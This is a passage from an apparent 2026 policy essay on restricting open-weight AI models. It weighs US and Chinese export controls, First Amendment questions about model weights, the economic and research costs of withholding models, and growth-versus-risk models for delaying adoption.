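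Controls on business use serve a different purpose. The House committees worry that Chinese models may contain hidden faults, and that American firms will come to depend on them as they did on cheap Huawei equipment, which cost Congress $5 billion to remove. Companies can also rename and adapt a model and build it into other products, so nobody may know where it came from. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the administration was considering a rule in November that would make companies such as Airbnb say on their websites which Chinese models they use. This might help customers and inspectors find a faulty model, but it would not stop a criminal who had downloaded the same model from misusing it.

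Export controls are an even worse fit. Requiring a developer to check the nationality of everyone who downloads its weights would amount to a ban on open release. An essay in Just Security adds that such controls do little about misuse at home. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. American controls also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights, which only the Chinese government can do.

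### What Beijing might do

China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source, then called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks many people overlooked the second part when they took the speech as a promise that the releases would continue. He argues that Beijing wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

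The Chinese government can stop a release, so it evidently did not consider Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 too dangerous. Open releases have brought China prestige and customers for its cloud companies. They also suit developers that don't have enough chips to serve all their users themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the government already watches the domestic internet closely. He finds it more plausible that the policy will change because hacking with open models begins to hurt China. Criminals can use a Chinese model to attack a Chinese bank as easily as an American one.

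By late July, Beijing was considering export restrictions that would include open weights, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). On 16 October, the commerce ministry published a draft covering 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and one aim was to prevent misuse.

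The exemption makes sense because a licence can't affect weights that people already have. New releases matter more. If the simpler process applies to them, a developer such as Moonshot would need some form of permission before publishing a model on the list, and officials could refuse it for a model that was too good at hacking. China would then have a legally required check on open weights, while the American review remains officially voluntary. Officials might also use the requirement to keep valuable technology in China, or they might approve almost everything. The draft was not yet final in early December, although ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

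This gives the two governments something to negotiate about. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons made with AI, because a pandemic would hurt it too. A narrow agreement could, for example, bar developers in both countries from publishing any model that fails a shared biology test.

### Are weights speech?

An American law against publishing certain weights would face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as something like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the rules required him to get an export licence first. In 1999, a majority of a three-judge appeals court panel held that Snuffle's source code was expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect it.

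That ruling has no legal force because, according to Lawfare, the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then settled and let Bernstein publish. Other courts have still cited the opinion widely. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

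Weights are much harder to see as speech than source code is. A programmer can learn how Snuffle works by reading it, but nobody can tell what an author meant from billions of numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law could therefore restrict weights because of what they do, as courts have repeatedly allowed even for source code. In 2001, for instance, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

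Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models themselves have a clear claim to count as pure speech because they are models of human expression. A restriction would then have to survive strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest and go no further than necessary. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, so a narrow rule about pathogens might pass, but a ban on all Chinese models almost certainly would not.

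The First Amendment problem might remain even if a model is Chinese. Foreign companies abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information from them. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. If weights are speech, an American who wants to download Kimi K3 could make a similar argument.

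Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unresolved but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. Older cases show what these protections would be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required officials to decide within a short, fixed time. If they wanted to stop a film, they had to go to court themselves and prove their case, and the court had to rule quickly. Licensing rules also need definite criteria, so that officials can't refuse whatever they dislike. The judges in Bernstein's case objected that the encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no adequate court review.

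A licence for publishing weights could meet these standards. The law would list the dangerous abilities and the tests for them, and a government that wanted to block a release would have to show a judge the results. FRONTIER's July text does not meet the standards because it keeps most challenges out of court for too long.

American law normally prefers to punish harmful speech afterwards rather than stop it beforehand. But punishing a developer after it releases a model's weights leaves every copy in circulation. A deadline for official review is also riskier for weights than for films, because if officials miss it and the developer may then publish, no later ruling can undo the release. A judge would therefore need the power to grant a short extension, but only if the government could already point to a test the model had failed.

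## What is lost when a capable model is withheld?

When a government or developer withholds a model, users lose whatever advantage it has over the next best model they can get, for as long as the restriction lasts. Someone who plans holidays with a chatbot may barely notice using last year's model, while a security tester may find that the older model can't do the job at all. Economists have measured some of these losses for consumers and businesses, but claims about losses to scientists, doctors and safety researchers rest mostly on argument.

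### Ordinary users

Many people use chatbots for free, so sales are a poor measure of what chatbots are worth to them. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) cites a survey-based estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that chatbots give their users $97 billion of value beyond what they pay, which is roughly what users would lose if every chatbot disappeared.

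Restricting one model costs users far less than losing all chatbots would, because the others stay available. Suppose the $97 billion is a year's value and a new model would make chatbots 10 percent more useful to everyone. Each day's delay then costs users about $27 million, and an 18-day shutdown like June's costs about $480 million. The real loss in June was probably much smaller, since many people were already using other companies' chatbots. The 10 percent is also a guess, and the estimates rise or fall in proportion to it.

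### What open models save businesses

Nagle and Yue's own estimate covers businesses and software developers who pay for models by the amount of text processed. Their data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one connection. In the summer of 2025, closed models there cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, but closed models handled about 80 percent of the traffic.

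For each closed model in each week, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a standard test. If they found one, they assumed that all the closed model's customers switched to it, and multiplied the traffic by the difference in price. They repeated this with four tests and three ways of choosing the substitute. The median saving was 70.6 percent of all spending. That share of an estimated world market of $35.1 billion is $24.8 billion for 2025.

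The headline figure is money that customers could have saved but didn't, not the amount that a ban on open models would destroy. Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse, moving users of open models to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spending rose by only 1 to 3.5 percent, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This increase is a much better guide to the direct cost of losing open models in 2025, and it is at most a twentieth of the headline figure.

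Both estimates rest on strong assumptions. OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market, and its customers may be unusually willing to try alternatives. The method also compares models only on price and test scores. A bank may reasonably pay more for a supplier it can sue, so some of the $24.8 billion probably isn't waste. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

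The reverse calculation leaves out several benefits of open models, which Nagle and Yue think could be worth more than those they measured. It excludes the value to people who run models on their own machines or adapt them, and it holds closed models' prices constant. If closed developers faced less competition and raised prices by 10 percent, customers who kept buying as before would pay over $3 billion more a year, which is more than the entire direct saving.

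The figures are also out of date. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models have since reached 69.1 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter. If the direct saving had grown in proportion, it would now be about $1.2 billion to $4.1 billion, even if the market had not grown. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the rest of the market may have changed much less.

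A capability-based limit would do less harm than losing all open models, because it would apply only to the most capable ones. A shop that uses a cheap model to answer customers' emails could keep using it. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei described proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, entirely from mandatory testing.

Developers of the models above the threshold might still stop publishing them. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to a developer. Developers must therefore be publishing mainly for longer-term reasons, and an expensive test could lead some of them to keep their weights private. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede domestic open-weight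 developers the greatest potential threat to the American lead in AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the strongest American models are closed, though firms that build on open models would certainly suffer.

### Defenders, scientists and safety researchers

The clearest measurement of blocked work comes from computer security. In the test of 50 security tasks described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 without safeguards and none with its public safeguards. A professional tester without vetted access would have lost all the help the model could give with those tasks. She could now download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, unless her employer or clients forbid Chinese models, so the defenders who follow the strictest rules lose the most.

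Biology seems to have no public equivalent of that test. Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent in August, which suggests that the filters had been stopping a lot of harmless work. But a count of blocks doesn't show how much research the blocks delayed. A scientist whose request is refused may spend five minutes with another tool or may have to abandon the project. A developer could find out by having biologists judge a sample of blocked requests and asking the users what they did next.

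The loss to doctors and their patients could be much larger and harder to see. A patient who dies because a drug arrived a year late will never know that a better model might have helped. So far, though, nobody seems to have shown that restricting a model delayed a treatment.

Independent safety researchers lose the ability to study how a model stores knowledge, or how easily retraining removes its safeguards, because they need the weights for this work and can't do it through a chatbot. CSET attributes the main benefits of open models to anyone being able to inspect and alter them, but accepts that the effects are often ambiguous or hard to quantify. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He may be right about Anthropic's own researchers, who can work on its closed models, but outsiders don't have that access.

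### Countries that depend on foreign models

Many governments outside the United States and China want AI that no foreign power can switch off. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty of them are building language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Seventeen are starting from scratch, 19 are building on an existing open-weight model, and four are doing both, so 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights that somebody else published. The index measures this dependence but not what would be lost without open models, because it doesn't show what these governments would do instead or how much more it would cost them.

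If the supply of new open models stopped, the copies these countries already have would keep working but would soon fall behind. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raises this prospect and treats China's draft export controls as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. CNAS (2026) also cites a Reuters report that shortly before Xi's July speech, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, with options that went as far as barring public release.

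China looks unlikely to stop releasing open models entirely for now. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect it to keep releasing basic models freely, review frontier models for security risks, and keep only the most sensitive ones at home. A Straits Times columnist thinks Beijing is only making clear that it could stop the releases (*No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, 2026). She adds that stopping them would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own industry.

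The June shutdown gave foreign customers similar doubts about American models. Lawfare reports that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Lawfare expects the lost trust to be hard to repair. That is plausible, but these companies had something to sell, and their announcements don't show how many customers left Anthropic.

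The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, published in July, argues that locking other countries out serves neither America's economic nor its strategic interests. Chinese developers are only months behind, so a permanent block wouldn't work. The Economist advises other countries to build up their own AI industries and make it easy for their businesses to switch to non-American models in non-American data centres. If allies take this advice, the United States will lose sales and influence over how they use AI.

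But switching to open weights doesn't make a country fully independent. A September essay in Lawfare compares Chinese models to the telecoms equipment that China supplied cheaply to poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. Weights are also useless to a country that lacks the other technology needed to run them.

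### Power for the few with access

The Economist also warns that if officials hold back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would bring a sudden jump in what public models can do. AISI found that, until early 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, releasing everything after a two-year hold would make the tasks that public models can complete about 34 times as long in a single day.

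Gradual release avoids the jump but leaves someone in control of access. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, and that if AI becomes central to the economy, such ownership could separate free citizens from "corporate serfs". It concedes that open weights also remove any way to deny criminals access.

Defenders of vetted access can reply that a gatekeeper is less dangerous when it has to follow public rules. The rules could set out who qualifies and how quickly applicants must get an answer, and let rejected applicants appeal to someone other than the developer. Anthropic's tiers only partly meet this standard, because the company publishes its main requirements but can still withdraw access at its discretion. The Economist proposes that elected leaders decide how much risk to tolerate and that industry bodies do the testing under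 government oversight, as in finance and electricity. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a middle way, which it calls "responsible openness", combined with spending on technical safeguards and on preparing society.

Public criteria for access would make favouritism easier to spot and challenge. They would do less to reduce the concentration of power, because even a thousand fairly chosen organisations would have access to a model that everyone else lacked. That advantage disappears only when the limit ends, so the length of the limit matters a great deal.

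### Waiting to learn about the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep the old technology or switch to the new one. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one is a reason to think it less likely. A sector should switch once:

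extra output now > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being unable to switch back

In their example, people start out believing there is a 20 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology are stuck with it. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Putting their numbers into the formula gives the year in which each kind of sector should switch:

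| Yearly damage after a disaster, relative to the sector's output | New technology grows 0.6 points faster than the old | New technology grows 1.8 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Twice as large | Year 29 | Year 37 |
| Five times as large | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Surprisingly, faster progress should delay adoption in the dangerous sectors. A technology that improves faster will do more damage if people misuse it. Its long-run benefits are also so large that a few years' delay loses little by comparison. In the least dangerous sector, faster progress brings adoption forward.

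Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A single tax on the technology would slow every company, but couldn't stop a dangerous and profitable sector from adopting it first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this sandbox is better than no regulation.

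None of this justifies withholding a model for 40 years. The numbers are only an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 percent by doubling the median answer from a survey about existential risk. Their economic model leaves out the possibility that a foreign developer publishes an equivalent technology a few months later. They also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. If people instead learn mainly by using the technology, a ban delays the evidence that would justify lifting the ban. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more or might increase the risk, and that faster adoption can be best if something else prevents misuse.

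Their sandbox is also closer to use-based regulation, since it restricts which sectors can use the technology but leaves it available to the others. Withholding a model from everyone delays its use in every sector because of the risks in the most dangerous one. By their reasoning, that is wasteful unless nobody can separate the dangerous uses from the rest.

Delay can also help people adjust to changes that are harmless in themselves. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) compares the benefits that slower adoption postpones with the disruption it avoids. Some slower pace is better than immediate adoption if the technology's gains are below a threshold that depends on how well prepared society is.

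### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) considers the risk that AI kills everyone, which is far more extreme than most misuse. In the simpler of its two models, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual chance of human extinction. Jones compares this growth with the value of a year of life, which in the United States is about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying. Society should stop using AI when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10.

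When that happens depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra money. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57 percent more consumption and a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the stopping point is 5, which the United States has already passed, so society shouldn't use AI at all. Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up", but they show how sensitive the answer is to numbers that nobody knows.

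Jones's second model has a single, one-off risk of extinction. If each doubling of consumption again adds half as much as the last, the highest acceptable risk is:

| What AI provides | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 10 percent growth a year | 4.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% |
| 10 percent growth a year, and half the death rate | 29% |

Medical progress changes the answer far more than unlimited wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. Years of life can also be compared directly with the deaths that AI might cause, including deaths from misuse. In Righetti's scenario, engineered epidemics caused an expected 12,000 extra deaths a year. A restriction that prevented all of those deaths but held back treatments that would save 12,000 people a year would save no lives on balance.

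Jones also points out that poor people have more to gain from extra consumption, so they would accept more risk to get it. Limits that suit rich Americans may therefore be too strict for people in poor countries, who usually have no say in them.

Jones's models don't include a pause, though he notes that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk can be lowered. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online post that extends his work, adds pauses. After a correction to its code in August 2025, it found that a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

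### Time limits, reviews and exemptions

In both lines of work, waiting is worthwhile only if people meanwhile learn that the danger is smaller than they feared or find ways to reduce it. Officials who order a model withheld should therefore state what they are waiting for, such as a better filter, repairs to vulnerable software or the results of a laboratory trial. Once that arrives, or it becomes clear that it won't, they have no good reason to keep waiting.

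A limit on hacking ability does little good once open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken about four to seven months. A first review after three months would come before that point, and officials should review the limit again as soon as an equally capable open-weight model is released. Limits that expire unless officials renew them would be safer still, because officials who fear blame have little reason to lift a limit early.

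Reviews should also be able to tighten limits, because a filter that is too strict now could be too weak for next year's AI model. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, the ideal tax on a dangerous sector eventually falls to zero only if people learn about the risk faster than the technology improves.

The least dangerous uses should be exempt from the start, as they are in the sandbox. Jones's results suggest giving medical research high priority for vetted access, even though some of it needs the knowledge that makes the model dangerous.
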